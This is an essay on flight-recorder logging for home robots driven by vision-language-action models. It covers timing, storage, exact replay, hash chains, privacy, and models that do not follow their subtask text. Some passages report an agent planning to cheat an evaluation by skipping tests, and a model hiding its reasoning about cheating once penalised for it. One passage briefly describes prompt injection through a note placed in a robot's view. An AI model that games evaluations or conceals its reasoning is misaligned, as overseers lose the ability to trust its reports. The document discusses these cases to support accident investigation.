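The parts of Zhao and colleagues' robot run at different speeds. Its cameras deliver 30 images a second, and its joint positions are updated 60 times a second. The VLA model runs about twice a second, and the motor controller issues 200 commands a second, so one run of the model covers about 100 commands. The planner has no fixed rate and runs when another component requests a new plan.

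Timestamps alone can lead an investigator to the wrong line, as with the planner that writes to a buffer. Suppose the kitchen robot's planner writes line 42, "put the mug in the sink", at 08:14:07.1, and the tea spills at 08:14:07.4. An investigator who looks up the latest line before the spill will find line 42. But the robot was still executing a chunk that the controller had computed at 08:14:06.8, when line 41, "pick up the mug", was in force.

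The recorder can solve this by giving each line of text an identifier and storing it with every chunk computed from that line. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) proposes the same rule for software agents, whose logs should link each step to the earlier step whose output it used. For the spill, the chunk's record would contain "text 41", so investigators wouldn't have to infer the source from timestamps.

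Images and joint readings need identifiers too. Zhao and colleagues give the example of readings that arrive at 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60 seconds, while a component starts a new step at 0.50. If the component uses the latest reading, it takes the one from 0.35. If it uses everything from the last 0.30 seconds, it takes the readings from 0.20 and 0.35. The timestamps are the same either way, so without identifiers in the log, an investigator would have to guess which readings the component used.

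Some of the planner's lines of text never reach the arm. In Zhao and colleagues' system, a monitor sits between the planner and the VLA model. If the robot is halfway through step C when a new plan of A, B, C, D and E arrives, it finishes C and continues with D and E. The monitor drops a plan if the situation has changed too much since the planner started on it. A log of the planner's output would include all of these lines, so the recorder also has to store which one was active.

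Each chunk needs at least two timestamps, one for when the model took its inputs and one for when the chunk became available to the controller. A slow run can leave a large gap between them, and the woman may have moved her arm in that time. If a new chunk replaces an unfinished one, the record should also show how many steps of the old chunk the robot carried out. The draft standard helps a little, since it includes both the robot's clock time and the recorder's in case they disagree.

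The recorder's default rates are too slow for Helix 02 and would also miss most of the movement here. A controller that runs at 50 Hz issues 100 commands in the two seconds between motor records, so the recorder would keep one in 100. If each chunk lasted one second, every other chunk would be missing from the motor data. The default image rate would also keep only one in 100 images from a camera that takes ten a second.

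### How long the data would last

Storing all of a robot's text and joint positions is feasible, but storing all of its images is much harder. The estimates below assume a robot that records around the clock and produces 100 bytes of text a second, which is more than enough for subtask text and leaves room for some reasoning. They also assume 14 joints, each read 50 times a second at 4 bytes per reading, and three cameras, each taking ten images a second at 15 kB per image.

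| Data | Bytes per second | Per day | Time to fill 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 100 | 8.6 MB | about 317 years |
| Joint readings | 2,800 | 242 MB | about 11 years |
| Camera images | 450,000 | 39 GB | about 26 days |

The figure for joint data covers one set of values. Recording the chunk before the filter, the chunk after it and the measured motion would triple it to about 726 MB a day. At that rate, a terabyte would still take nearly four years to fill. A robot that works four hours a day would need a sixth of these amounts.

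So a manufacturer could keep the words and the motor data for the life of the robot, but it would have to delete most images within weeks or copy them elsewhere. The obvious approach is to overwrite images on a rolling basis and automatically save those from around any incident. That works for a burn that makes someone shout or press a stop button, but if nobody reports the harm for two months, the investigator would have the words "pick up the mug" without an image of the mug. Keeping text longer than images could therefore leave investigators relying on the text when they are least able to check it.

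The recorder could save storage by keeping only the images that the model used. At two runs a second, the three cameras would then produce 7.8 GB a day, and a terabyte would last about four months. But the investigator would lose the video between runs and could miss a spill, which can happen in half a second.

Compression is another option, and the 15 kB figure already depends on it. Even the 84×84-pixel images in *BiGym 2.0* take up 21 kB each uncompressed, and a 224×224-pixel image, a common input size for VLA models, takes up about 150 kB. Saving only the images the model used, at the larger size and uncompressed, would take 78 GB a day. Most compression that shrinks an image tenfold also alters it slightly, so rerunning the model on the saved copy may produce a different movement. One way to avoid this would be to compress each image first and give the model the decompressed copy, so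 that the recorder and the model have identical data.

*Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) describes a robotic black box that saves space by ignoring insignificant changes in a signal. It ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and stored its data on a memory card. This approach makes sense for an arm that has not moved for an hour, but somebody has to decide in advance which changes are insignificant. A slight tilt of the wrist may not matter when the robot holds an empty mug, but it could spill a full one. For robots that walk and handle objects, *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends recording sensor data, ideally without loss.

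Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep complete logs for a set period, with a longer period for agents that do riskier work and an extension if an investigation begins. They cite Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. The European Union's AI Act requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which Mahale contrasts with the ten years it requires for their technical documentation. On the assumptions above, six months of images would take up about 7 TB, while ten years of text would fit in 32 GB.

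### What exact replay needs

Replay means running the recorded model again on its recorded inputs. Because the low-level stage draws its output at random, an investigator who wants to repeat one particular draw needs the random numbers behind it:

$$A = f(z,\ \text{images},\ \text{joint readings},\ \text{memory},\ \varepsilon;\ \theta)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ stands for the random numbers and $\theta$ for the model's weights, the values it learned in training. With all of these fixed, the model should produce the same action chunk $A$ every time. Zhao and colleagues prove a similar result for a system with several components. Their proof requires the starting state of each component, the outside inputs, when each component ran and released its output, and either the random seeds or the outputs themselves.

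In a test on a simulated bouncing ball, the software produced the same sequence of events in all 100 runs, while a version that processed messages in order of arrival, with artificial delays, produced many different sequences. The test shows that the method removes one source of variation, the order in which components exchange data, but not that a VLA model on a real robot will repeat its movements exactly.

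#### Random sampling

Many VLA models create an action chunk by starting from random numbers, called noise, and refining them step by step into a movement. Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) show in *You've Got a Golden Ticket* that the starting noise can greatly affect what the robot does. In one simulated task, a robot had to reach a finish line without touching any obstacles. The researchers tried 300 sets of starting noise, holding each fixed for a whole attempt, and the robot took a wide variety of routes. In 46 of 51 simulated and real tasks, they found a fixed set that did better than fresh noise.

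A kitchen robot given the same images and the same four words could likewise have reached to the left or right of the woman's arm. Without the noise, or the seed that generated it, an investigator could rerun the model a thousand times and usefully estimate how often it would have burned her, but could not reproduce the movement that burned her.

Recording the seed is complicated because robot models handle randomness in different ways. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026), which compares several of them on safety tests, reports that OpenVLA needs no seed because its method involves no randomness. DreamZero's released code fixes the seed at 1140. A cloud service that generated video for the same project could use a new random seed for every request, because the researchers had not set one.

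A seed can also fail to reproduce the right numbers in a substitution test. Suppose the robot draws all its random numbers from one sequence, using some to choose words and the next ones to start the movement. An investigator who supplies different words changes how many numbers the first stage uses, so the movement starts from different noise. The arm may then move differently even if the words had no influence on it. Mahale solves this by deriving each random draw from the identifiers of the run and the step, so that the movement gets the same noise whatever came before it. This adds no overhead if developers design it in, but they cannot add it to a recording afterwards.

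Mahale also wants the log to hold the probabilities from which the model drew each word fragment, or a summary of them, and admits that this item takes the most storage of any on the list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments and 4 bytes per probability, each fragment the model produces would need 400 kB. At about 25 fragments a second, that is more than 860 GB a day. Leaving the probabilities out seems reasonable for a home robot, since Mahale says that estimates of a step's influence would be less precise but still possible.

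#### Hardware and shared servers

Even with every random number fixed, a rerun can give a different answer, because computers round the result of each addition and the order of the additions can slightly change the total. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) reports that some of its results varied by 2–4% between a standard processor and a graphics processor for this reason, so its records include the processor type as well as the random seed.

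Shared servers add to the problem because they process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. When two words have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and everything that follows can then change. Mahale cites a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, the setting that always picks the highest-scoring word. It received 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 word fragments and diverged at the next one. With software that kept batch size from affecting the calculation, all 1,000 answers matched.

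The same test suggests that a four-word subtask is less likely to vary than a long reasoning trace, though where the outputs diverge will depend on the prompt. A model on the robot's own computer is also easier to replay than one on a shared server. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a local model replayed exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed. The record should therefore identify the processor, the software versions and any rounding of the model's weights to save memory, and the manufacturer should keep a working copy of that setup.

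#### Remote models that change

A planner that runs on another company's servers may have changed by the time an investigation starts. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a black-box recorder for software agents, points out that providers change model weights and request routing without notice. A model name in the log might then refer to a different model a month later.

Zhao and colleagues deal with this by storing the remote model's original output and feeding it back in during replay. If a robot has a remote planner and an onboard controller, the investigator can then give the controller "pick up the mug" again, or different words, and see what movement results. But the investigator can no longer use replay to find out why the planner chose to pick up the mug, unless the provider has kept the old version of the planner and allows access to it. Ezell and colleagues want developers to set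 up secure access to the model version and software that were in use at the time of a serious incident.

#### How close is close enough?

An investigator should therefore rerun the decision with nothing changed before testing any alternative. *Causal Agent Replay* reports how often the repeated action matches the original. Mahale adds that nobody should report an effect smaller than the variation between unchanged reruns. If the kitchen robot's wrist angle varied by 2 degrees between identical runs, a 1-degree change after someone replaced "pick up the mug" would not show that the replacement had an effect.

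Putting text back into a model can slightly change its output. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports tests on a VLA model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. Repeated runs in simulation were byte-identical, but reinserting the reasoning the model had just written, unchanged, shifted the first action in the chunk by up to 0.024 in the one situation checked. This small shift is the right baseline for judging the effect of different words.

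Repeating a decision is much easier than repeating the accident. In *BiGym 2.0*, the simulator saves the position and speed of everything in the scene, and 20 replays of one recorded demonstration were identical at every step. Nobody can save the state of a real kitchen like that. An investigator can rerun one chunk on its recorded images, but if the new chunk differs, the cameras would have seen something else from then on, and no recording of that exists. A simulated kitchen can supply the missing images only if it closely matches the real one. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* rebuilt its simulated environment partway through and found a real difference from the original, so a rule set in advance barred comparing results across the two.

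Approximate replay can still be useful. *A Semantic Autonomy Framework for VLM-Integrated Indoor Mobile Robots* (2026) describes an experiment that ran archived records from a mobile robot through other vision-language models, using the original prompts but no robot. The researchers fixed the random seeds but warned that the processor might still give different results. Their replay also left out the requests that the original system had failed to resolve, which are the records that matter most in an accident investigation.

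### Models that reason without words

Some robots have no subtask text or reasoning trace to record. The layers of Figure's Helix 02, for example, exchange lists of numbers. Other robots reason at length, but in the same unreadable form. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, built a VLA model of this kind because they think language is too coarse for controlling movement. They argue that a step described in words can last for many action chunks and is only weakly connected to the chunk the robot needs now. Compared with Physical Intelligence's π0.5, their model raised the average subtask success rate by 40.4% on one real robot and 26.3% on another. Gains like these may well lead other developers to give up readable reasoning too.

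Before it produces a series of action chunks, the model generates a small set of vectors (lists of numbers). One part of the network converts the vectors into compact codes, and another converts the codes into the form that the action-producing part uses. A recorder could store any of the three. The codes look like the best choice, since anyone with the right version of the model could recompute the final form from them.

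The codes also had to be usable outside the run that created them. During training, a second copy of the model, made by averaging the first one's weights over time, had to predict the correct actions from the first copy's codes. An investigator could therefore feed the stored codes back in, or substitute codes from a run in which the mug was empty, and see whether the arm moved differently. The codes need more space than text, but the amount is manageable: eight vectors of 1,024 numbers, produced twice a second at 4 bytes per number, would take up 5.7 GB a day. These sizes are assumptions, since designs vary.

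A judge or an insurance assessor could not read the codes directly. Someone could train another model to translate them into words, and it might output "the mug is empty". That sentence would look just like a line from a reasoning trace, but it would be different evidence, because a recorded trace existed before the movement and may have influenced it, while the translation was produced during the investigation. The translation's accuracy depends on the examples used to train the translator, and a fluent sentence doesn't show whether those examples included mugs of tea.

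Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, distinguish between accounts that merely rationalise an outcome and explanations that people can test. A translation should be treated as a rationalisation until someone tests it. If "the mug is empty" is right, the translator should give the same words for other runs with empty mugs and different words for runs with full ones. Replacing the codes with ones from a full-mug run should also change how the robot handles the mug. An investigator who files the translation should label it with its date and the version of the model that produced it, as with any other expert opinion, and keep the original numbers so that another expert can challenge the translation.

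## Should reasoning text be kept as evidence, and how can the record be protected?

Readable text takes little storage space, but designers of recorders for AI systems disagree about whether to keep all of it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a recorder for software agents that deliberately omits the model's reasoning. It stores the action the model proposed (the tool's name and arguments), the safety rules that applied, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. They argue that reasoning traces vary too much between model providers and versions to be a stable part of the record. Traces also raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid customers from logging them.

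Guidance from an international AI safety meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026 takes the opposite view. It asks developers of AI agents to log reasoning traces, including how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information affected its decisions.

### What the reasoning adds

Investigators lose little without the reasoning text when the proposed action is easy to read. If a coding agent deletes a company's live database, people will mostly argue about which command ran, whether the agent was working on the live system or a test copy, and whether anyone approved it. The recorder by Bindschaedler and colleagues covers all three. The reasoning might help explain the action, but it might also be a plausible story that misleads investigators.

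However, a log of proposed actions cannot include a plan that the agent considered and dropped. Suppose the kitchen robot had written, "The mug may be full. I could ask first, but I will clear it now." That would suggest that the cameras had picked up the hazard, so an investigator would look harder at why the robot cleared the mug without asking. An investigator who had only the words "pick up the mug" would not have that lead. Ezell and colleagues cite a software case in which one of OpenAI's agents wrote out a plan to cheat in an evaluation by skipping the tests of its code. Without the reasoning text, someone could have mistaken the skipped tests for an oversight.

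Reasoning text may also help distinguish an attack from a mistake. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), a paper on securing a software agent, warns that without decision traces it is hard to tell harmful misoperation from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. A robot could read such instructions from a note stuck above the sink. Recorded images would show that the note was in view, but a trace that mentioned it would give investigators a much better lead.

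The case for recording text is stronger for robots because the proposed action may be an action chunk of 800 numbers. Read literally, the rule in *Agent Flight Recorder* could leave the investigator with only those numbers. In a hierarchical VLA, though, the controller is in effect the planner's tool, so the recorder would keep "pick up the mug" as a proposed action. In a single network such as π0.5, the same text could count as internal reasoning and be dropped. The evidence should not depend on this design difference, so a robot's recorder should keep subtask text wherever the robot produces it. Whether it should also keep longer reasoning traces remains in dispute.

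The objections to keeping reasoning text vary in strength. Differences between models make it hard to compare thousands of incidents across manufacturers, but they matter much less to someone investigating a single burn injury when the model version is known. Contracts are an obstacle only for companies that rent their planner instead of training their own. Privacy is the most serious objection for a robot in a home.

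Recording traces could also make them less informative. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour. A manufacturer that expects a court to read its robots' reasoning has an incentive to train them to make it sound more innocent. No recorder can prevent this, so investigators would also need to know how the manufacturer trained the model.

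*TRACE* (2026) suggests a possible compromise, a structured record of each piece of reasoning with fields for the claim, the evidence offered, any tests, what was missing and the verdict. For the kitchen robot, the claim might be "mug is empty", the evidence an image from 08:14:06.7, and the test "none". An investigator could check the claim against the image and see that the robot never tested it. This format would also leave out much of the incidental detail about the household. But the model's text has to be converted into these entries, and this could be done badly. The paper also states that its scores measure whether a record follows the format's rules, not whether the reasoning was good.

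Some laboratory robots already record reasoning alongside their sensor data and commands. *Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments* (2025) describes a system whose perception software logs which vision methods it combined to interpret a scene. That log records steps the program carried out, whereas a VLA model's reasoning trace may not have influenced the robot's movement. The trace still seems worth keeping for a limited time, as long as the log labels it as an explanation generated by the model.

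### How a hash chain exposes changes

Whatever the recorder keeps, an investigator needs to know that nobody has altered it since. The usual method relies on a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short code called a hash. Changing one letter of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to find other data with the same hash. In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the record before it:

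$$h_i = H(\text{record}_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous record's hash, and the two bars mean that the recorder joins the two pieces of data before hashing them. The table shows three records from the kitchen, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. Hashes from SHA-256, the function that Bindschaedler and colleagues use, have 64 characters.

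| Record | Contents | Previous hash | This record's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 08:14:05.9, text 41, "pick up the mug" | 0000 | 7f3a |
| 2 | 08:14:06.8, chunk from text 41, wrist 12 degrees | 7f3a | c20e |
| 3 | 08:14:07.1, text 42, "put the mug in the sink" | c20e | 51b8 |

At 08:15 the robot sends the latest hash, 51b8, to an outside party such as an insurer, which cannot learn anything about the breakfast from it.

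A month later, someone at the manufacturer changes record 1 to "wait for instructions". Its hash becomes e94d, which no longer matches the 7f3a stored in record 2. The forger can fix this by putting e94d into record 2, which changes that record's hash to 1d66. Putting 1d66 into record 3 then changes the final hash to a07c. The three records now agree with each other, but the final hash doesn't match the insurer's copy, 51b8, which the forger cannot change.

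The outside copy is therefore essential, as a test by Bindschaedler and colleagues shows. They edited and deleted events at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain alone detected the changes at nine positions but missed those at the last event, because no later event contained its hash. They also created forks, which are internally consistent alternative histories. The chain alone detected none of these, while comparison with the hashes stored outside detected all ten.

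The checksum in the draft standard by Winfield and colleagues is much weaker. It is easy to recompute after a change and covers only one record, so someone could delete record 2 and the checksums of records 1 and 3 would still be valid. A manufacturer could add a hash chain without waiting for a new draft by storing the previous record's hash in the field the draft sets aside for manufacturers. The draft's rule that new records overwrite the oldest would not break the chain. If the recorder overwrote record 1, record 2 would still contain its hash, 7f3a, and an investigator could still check every record from there to the lodged hash.

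### How often to lodge a hash, and where

Bindschaedler and colleagues group events into batches, usually of 100, and store one 32-byte hash per batch on a public blockchain. They compute it with a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes within a batch in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash is left. Someone can then prove that a record belongs to a batch of 100 by supplying about seven other hashes, without revealing the other 99 records.

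The process added about 48 microseconds to a typical event, too little to noticeably slow a robot. At the fees assumed for a low-cost blockchain, lodging hashes for 100,000 events cost $2.30. A home robot that works four hours a day and records two action chunks a second would produce 28,800 events a day. Lodging a hash for every 100 events, or every 50 seconds, would cost about $240 a year, while lodging one for every 1,000 events, or about every eight minutes, would cost $24.

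An eight-minute gap between hashes is probably short enough for a home. Anything the robot has recorded since its last hash can be altered, but a company that wanted to hide a burn would have to learn of it before the next hash was sent. A bigger worry is that the robot might stop sending hashes, either because the Wi-Fi failed or because someone wanted more time to alter the record, so the outside party should watch for late ones. A blockchain seems unnecessary. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend one for parties that have not agreed on anyone neutral, but a manufacturer and a customer could name a timestamping service in the sales contract.

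### What an intact chain does not prove

A match with the lodged hash proves that the records have not changed since the robot sent the hash, but not that they were true. If the model wrote "the mug is empty" about a full mug, the chain preserves the error, which is useful to an investigator. If the manufacturer's software replaced the model's text before it reached the recorder, the chain preserves the replacement. An attacker who takes over the robot's computer can also write false records from then on, and they will fit the chain.

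The chain also does not prove that the record is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not a goal, because their recorder cannot protect an event that never reaches it. For future work, they suggest using secure hardware to run the software that every action must pass through, which could prove to an outsider that nobody had modified the software. The text identifiers stored with each action chunk would be a simpler way to expose some omissions, since a chunk that refers to text 41 when the log has no text 41 would show that something is missing.

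### A working recorder and its limits

*NovaFabric*'s open-source recorder implements many of these ideas. It saves each run as a folder of files and lists a hash for every evidence file. Users can seal a run with a digital signature, which links the folder to the holder of the signing key. The seal can also include a timestamp from an outside authority and an entry in a log designed to be append-only.

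Mohsen Seyedkazemi Ardebili distinguishes between an intact record and a trusted one. Anyone can create a signing key, or even a timestamp authority, so a folder can pass every check for alteration even if nobody reliable has vouched for the signer or the time. If the robot's manufacturer supplied both the signature and the timestamp, the woman with the scalded arm would have little reason to accept them. NovaFabric includes a ledger meant to hold a company to its past records, but the ledger so far stores its reference points only locally. Ardebili acknowledges that it therefore shows internal consistency but provides no independent confirmation.

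NovaFabric has five replay modes, but only two of them rerun the program. Forensic mode displays the record, semantic mode scores the recorded responses by text similarity, and exact mode only reports whether a run meets the conditions for exact replay. Mocked mode runs the original command again with the stored model responses and, by default, treats any divergence from the record as a failure. Intervention mode, which is experimental, substitutes a different model response and lets the rest of the program run with it.

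Intervention mode is close to a substitution test, but on a robot, running the rest of the program could move an arm. NovaFabric blocks actions with outside effects unless the operator permits them. A version for robots would have to send movement commands to a file or a simulator instead of the robot.

Ardebili does not claim exact replay of models on other companies' servers, and the report presents no new experiments. The most important limitation for a home is that NovaFabric stores full prompts and model responses at every recording level, even "minimal". Its secret scanner matches known patterns, such as some types of access key, and does not reliably catch personal information.

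### What the record reveals about a household

A robot's cameras and microphones record everyone in the room, including people who never agreed to it. *Is it always watching?* (2025) reports interviews about social robots for the home, in which one participant wondered how much privacy people give up just by being near such a robot. Some participants disliked the data collection but considered it inevitable. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) examined English-language privacy policies from major smart-home brands and found that, when they mentioned bystanders at all, they typically did so in obscure disclaimers that tried to shift responsibility to the device's owner.

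Subtask text can be as revealing as video, so deleting the video would not protect the household's privacy. "Bring the glucose meter" every morning suggests diabetes, and "put the wine bottle in the recycling" five times a week suggests heavy drinking. Reasoning traces can reveal even more, since a model might write that a visitor looks unsteady or that a couple is arguing. Text is also far easier to search than video.

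Removing revealing words helps, but not reliably. *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely* (Xu and Ayday, 2026) used 120 simulated home scenes to test what someone could infer from the data that a home robot passes to other software, including logs. When the robot's instructions gave the target as a region of the room instead of naming the object, an attacker's score for identifying the type of object fell from a perfect 1.000 to 0.077. The robot still succeeded 99.5% of the time.

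The results for maps were less encouraging. Three versions of a map guided the robot equally well, but an attacker given a slightly altered copy could match it to the right scene between 53% and 97% of the time. Versions with less explicit detail were not always safer, and their safety ranking changed when Xu and Ayday repeated the test on another set of simulated houses.

An investigator may need the name of an object that was removed from the log to protect privacy. If the log records only that the robot reached into region 4, nobody can tell whether the planner chose the insulin or the orange juice. It would make sense to send only the region to outside services and keep the name in an encrypted record on the robot.

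### Encrypting, deleting and preserving

Encryption protects the record against thieves and curious employees without destroying any evidence. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own key, so that an auditor can open three events out of a thousand and nothing else. An investigator could read the records from around the spill without reading the rest of the records from breakfast. This works only if whoever holds the keys cooperates, because each event's key is derived from a key for the whole batch. A court that obtained a batch key could read all 100 events in the batch, which cover 50 seconds. The batch keys are derived from a single master secret, so anyone who obtained it could read the entire record.

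Somebody also has to hold that secret. If the manufacturer holds it, the household must trust the manufacturer not to look at the record. The household could hold it instead, but could lose it or refuse to open a record that would clear the manufacturer. Requiring a key from each would prevent the manufacturer from looking alone, but the record would still be unreadable if either key were lost or withheld.

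Short retention gives stronger protection, since nobody can steal or demand data that no longer exists. But it is the worst option for investigating harm that people notice late, such as when a robot has been skipping someone's tablets for weeks. Deleting a short text may also not be enough if its hash remains, because someone could hash a few thousand likely commands and look for a match. Adding a random number to each text before hashing it, and deleting that number with the text, prevents this.

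Destroying an encryption key can serve as deletion, but it has gaps. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, destroying one event's key achieves nothing while the batch key survives. By the same logic, destroying the batch key would not be enough while the master secret survives, because the secret could regenerate it. NovaFabric can encrypt each person's details under their own key and destroy that key on request. But the user has to name the person when the recording is made, so the method is little help to a neighbour who drops in. It also does not cover images or other media.

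Overwriting data quickly and preserving it only after a trigger keeps the least data about ordinary life, but it relies on the robot to detect the accident. The trigger could be a shout, the stop button, or a mismatch in the motor data, such as a wrist that turns 31 degrees on a command for 12. Rose's care robot did not detect her fall, so an automatic trigger would probably have missed it. People in the home, including visitors, therefore need a simple way to preserve the record themselves.

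Preservation should also be narrow. NovaFabric lets an organisation place a legal hold on records, but while any hold is active, the software refuses every request to erase personal data. If a manufacturer used one installation for all its customers, a hold placed after a burn in one kitchen could block erasure for everyone else. Ardebili plans narrower holds.

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends that systems for tracing agents support redaction, limits on retention or summaries in place of full content. A redacted record no longer matches its hash in a hash chain. The recorder can avoid this problem by hashing each field separately and putting only those hashes in the chain. An investigator could then verify the subtask text and the motor data even after the reasoning trace has been removed. The same method could ease the contract problem, since a provider could keep the reasoning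 text and give the robot's recorder only its hash. The provider could not alter the text later without detection, though it could still lose it.

Some of this data may exist even without a recorder. *Beyond Tasks* (2026) discusses companion robots that adapt to a household by accumulating experience over long periods. It treats how long to keep data and how to protect bystanders as open questions. A household's consent to an accident recorder should not count as consent for the manufacturer to train models on what it records.

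A home robot should probably encrypt everything, keep subtask text and motor data for some months, and overwrite images, sound and reasoning traces within days unless someone preserves them. The reasoning should be deleted along with the images it describes, because without them investigators can't check a statement like "the mug is empty", yet it still reveals private information about someone's kitchen.

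## Does the robot do what its recorded subtask says?

A well-protected log can prove that a robot's planner output "pick up the plate" at 08:14, but the arm may still have picked up the mug. Nothing in the design of a hierarchical VLA forces the low-level stage to follow the text. It may misidentify the object, lack the skill to carry out the command, or ignore the command and do what it usually does in a similar scene. Short commands are easy to compare with a video of the arm, while longer reasoning traces need other tests.

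### Correct plans, wrong movements

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, studied a model that writes a plan before it acts. The plan lists all the steps of the task, the steps already completed and the next step. In one simulated task, the instruction was to put a can of soup and some butter in a basket. The model correctly wrote that it needed to pick up the soup, but the arm then grasped the cream cheese.

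Wu and colleagues call this an "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap", which they define as a mismatch between the text plan and the physical outcome of the movements that follow it. Despite the name, the definition only concerns whether the outcome matches the plan, not whether the plan caused the movements. If the arm had picked up the soup, there would have been no gap, even if the plan had played no part in the movement.

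On tasks like those in its training data, the model's text plans were 100% accurate, and most failures happened when it generated the movements. A log of those plans would show no errors, even for failed attempts.

The training method helps explain this. It scores the model separately on predicting the text and on copying the demonstrated movements, and neither score penalises a movement whose outcome differs from the one in the text. Control is also harder to learn than planning. A vision-language model needs few robot examples to write sensible plans, but the same examples may not be enough to teach it to move an arm reliably. More data may not solve the problem. Wu and colleagues suspect that as a model learns a wider range of movements, it becomes more likely to produce one that doesn't fit its plan.

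### When the controller does not recognise a word

*Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes a real robot that was given the task of putting a screw on a plate, with a corn cob and a mushroom also on the table. Google's Gemini 3.0 was the planner, and a separate VLA model controlled the arm.

The planner issued the command "Grasp the screw", but the arm picked up the corn. The planner detected the mistake in the next image, output "Release the corn" and then repeated the original command. The planner's command was right in all four attempts, but the arm took the corn twice and the mushroom twice.

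The word "screw" did not appear in the controller's training data, although the arm could physically handle the object. When the planner could use only subtask commands, the robot completed an average of 30% of the steps in the screw task. That figure rose to 80% when the planner could also point to a position in the image or give a direction such as "move left", so the controller's problem was mostly with the name.

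In other cases the controller recognises the objects but can't make the movement. Chen and colleagues also tested OpenVLA, an open-source model, on ordinary commands such as putting a carrot on a plate. It succeeded in 75% of trials with a spoon or a carrot at the usual height, but in only 8.3% of trials with a carrot or a mushroom when the plate or pot was higher. The command was equally clear at both heights, so the logged text wouldn't show the difference.

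The screw example also suggests that an investigator should read more than one line. If "Release the corn" comes straight after "Grasp the screw", the investigator can spot the error even without video. This only works if the planner checks the scene again and has time to write another line. If a robot spilled hot tea, the tea would probably reach someone's arm before the planner wrote that line.

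When Chen and colleagues told their robot to "move left" with an empty gripper, it typically moved left and down, towards something it could pick up. If it was already holding an object, it might move left and up, towards a container. They attribute this to the demonstrations, in which a robot that moves left with an empty gripper is usually about to grasp something. If "move left" ended with the gripper around a hot mug, an investigator would find it hard to say whether the robot had followed the command.

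### Why a robot can ignore its instructions

Most demonstrations for training robots come from people who repeat one task many times in one scene. If every scene with a cabinet comes with the instruction "open the cabinet", a model can learn the right movement from the picture alone. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, call this the vision shortcut and explain it with a result from information theory:

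$$I(\text{action};\ \text{language} \mid \text{image}) \le H(\text{language} \mid \text{image})$$

The right-hand side is an entropy, which measures how uncertain the instruction is to someone who has seen the image. The left-hand side is the mutual information, which measures how much the instruction adds to what the image reveals about the action. The mutual information equals the entropy minus the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the action too. This remaining uncertainty is never negative, so the mutual information cannot exceed the entropy.

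Suppose one breakfast table appears in the training data with four equally common commands. The uncertainty about the command is then 2 bits, and a model needs the words to choose the right movement. If the command is "pick up the mug" 95% of the time and "pick up the plate" the other 5%, the uncertainty falls to about 0.29 bits. If the command is always "pick up the mug", the uncertainty is zero, and the words add nothing to what the model can get from the picture.

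Lian and colleagues conclude that this prevents a model from learning to depend on the instruction. That seems slightly too strong, because the formula describes the training data, not the model. When the uncertainty is zero, a model that follows the instruction and one that ignores it can fit the demonstrations equally well. Training therefore doesn't favor the model that follows the instruction, but could still produce it.

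Lian and colleagues trained a model on images alone to find out how much of a task a robot can do without words. It succeeded 44.6% of the time across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a similar model given instructions. This shows that a model could largely infer the tasks from the scenes. It does not prove that the second model ignored its instructions, because the first was trained without any.

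Their next experiment makes the explanation more convincing. LIBERO is a widely used collection of simulated tabletop tasks. In three of its four sets, each scene goes with one task, and the model succeeded 86.0% to 99.6% of the time without instructions, close to the 92.0% to 98.8% with them. In the fourth set, the same scene can go with several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove, and the model succeeded 97.4% of the time with instructions but only 9.8% without them. So ordinary training can produce a robot that uses instructions, provided the demonstrations make them necessary.

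### Same scene, different command

A more direct test is to take a robot trained with instructions, leave everything on the table where it is, and ask for a different object. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Encoded but Not in Control*. For example, they replaced "ketchup" with "milk" in the instruction "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". The milk was in view and within reach, and in the simulated tests the models had seen each object during training.

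The simulated tests covered four models and ten scenes. Two of the models were VLA models, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, and two were world-action models, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. The two VLA models also controlled real robots in six more scenes. In the table, the "usual object" is the one named in the scene's original instruction.

| Setting | Model | Completed the task with the object named | Completed it with the usual object |
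|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 0.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 5.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 3.3% | 90.8% |

The real robot with GR00T N1.7 put an object in the basket in about 94% of trials, but it was nearly always the wrong object, so these failures were not caused by a lack of dexterity.

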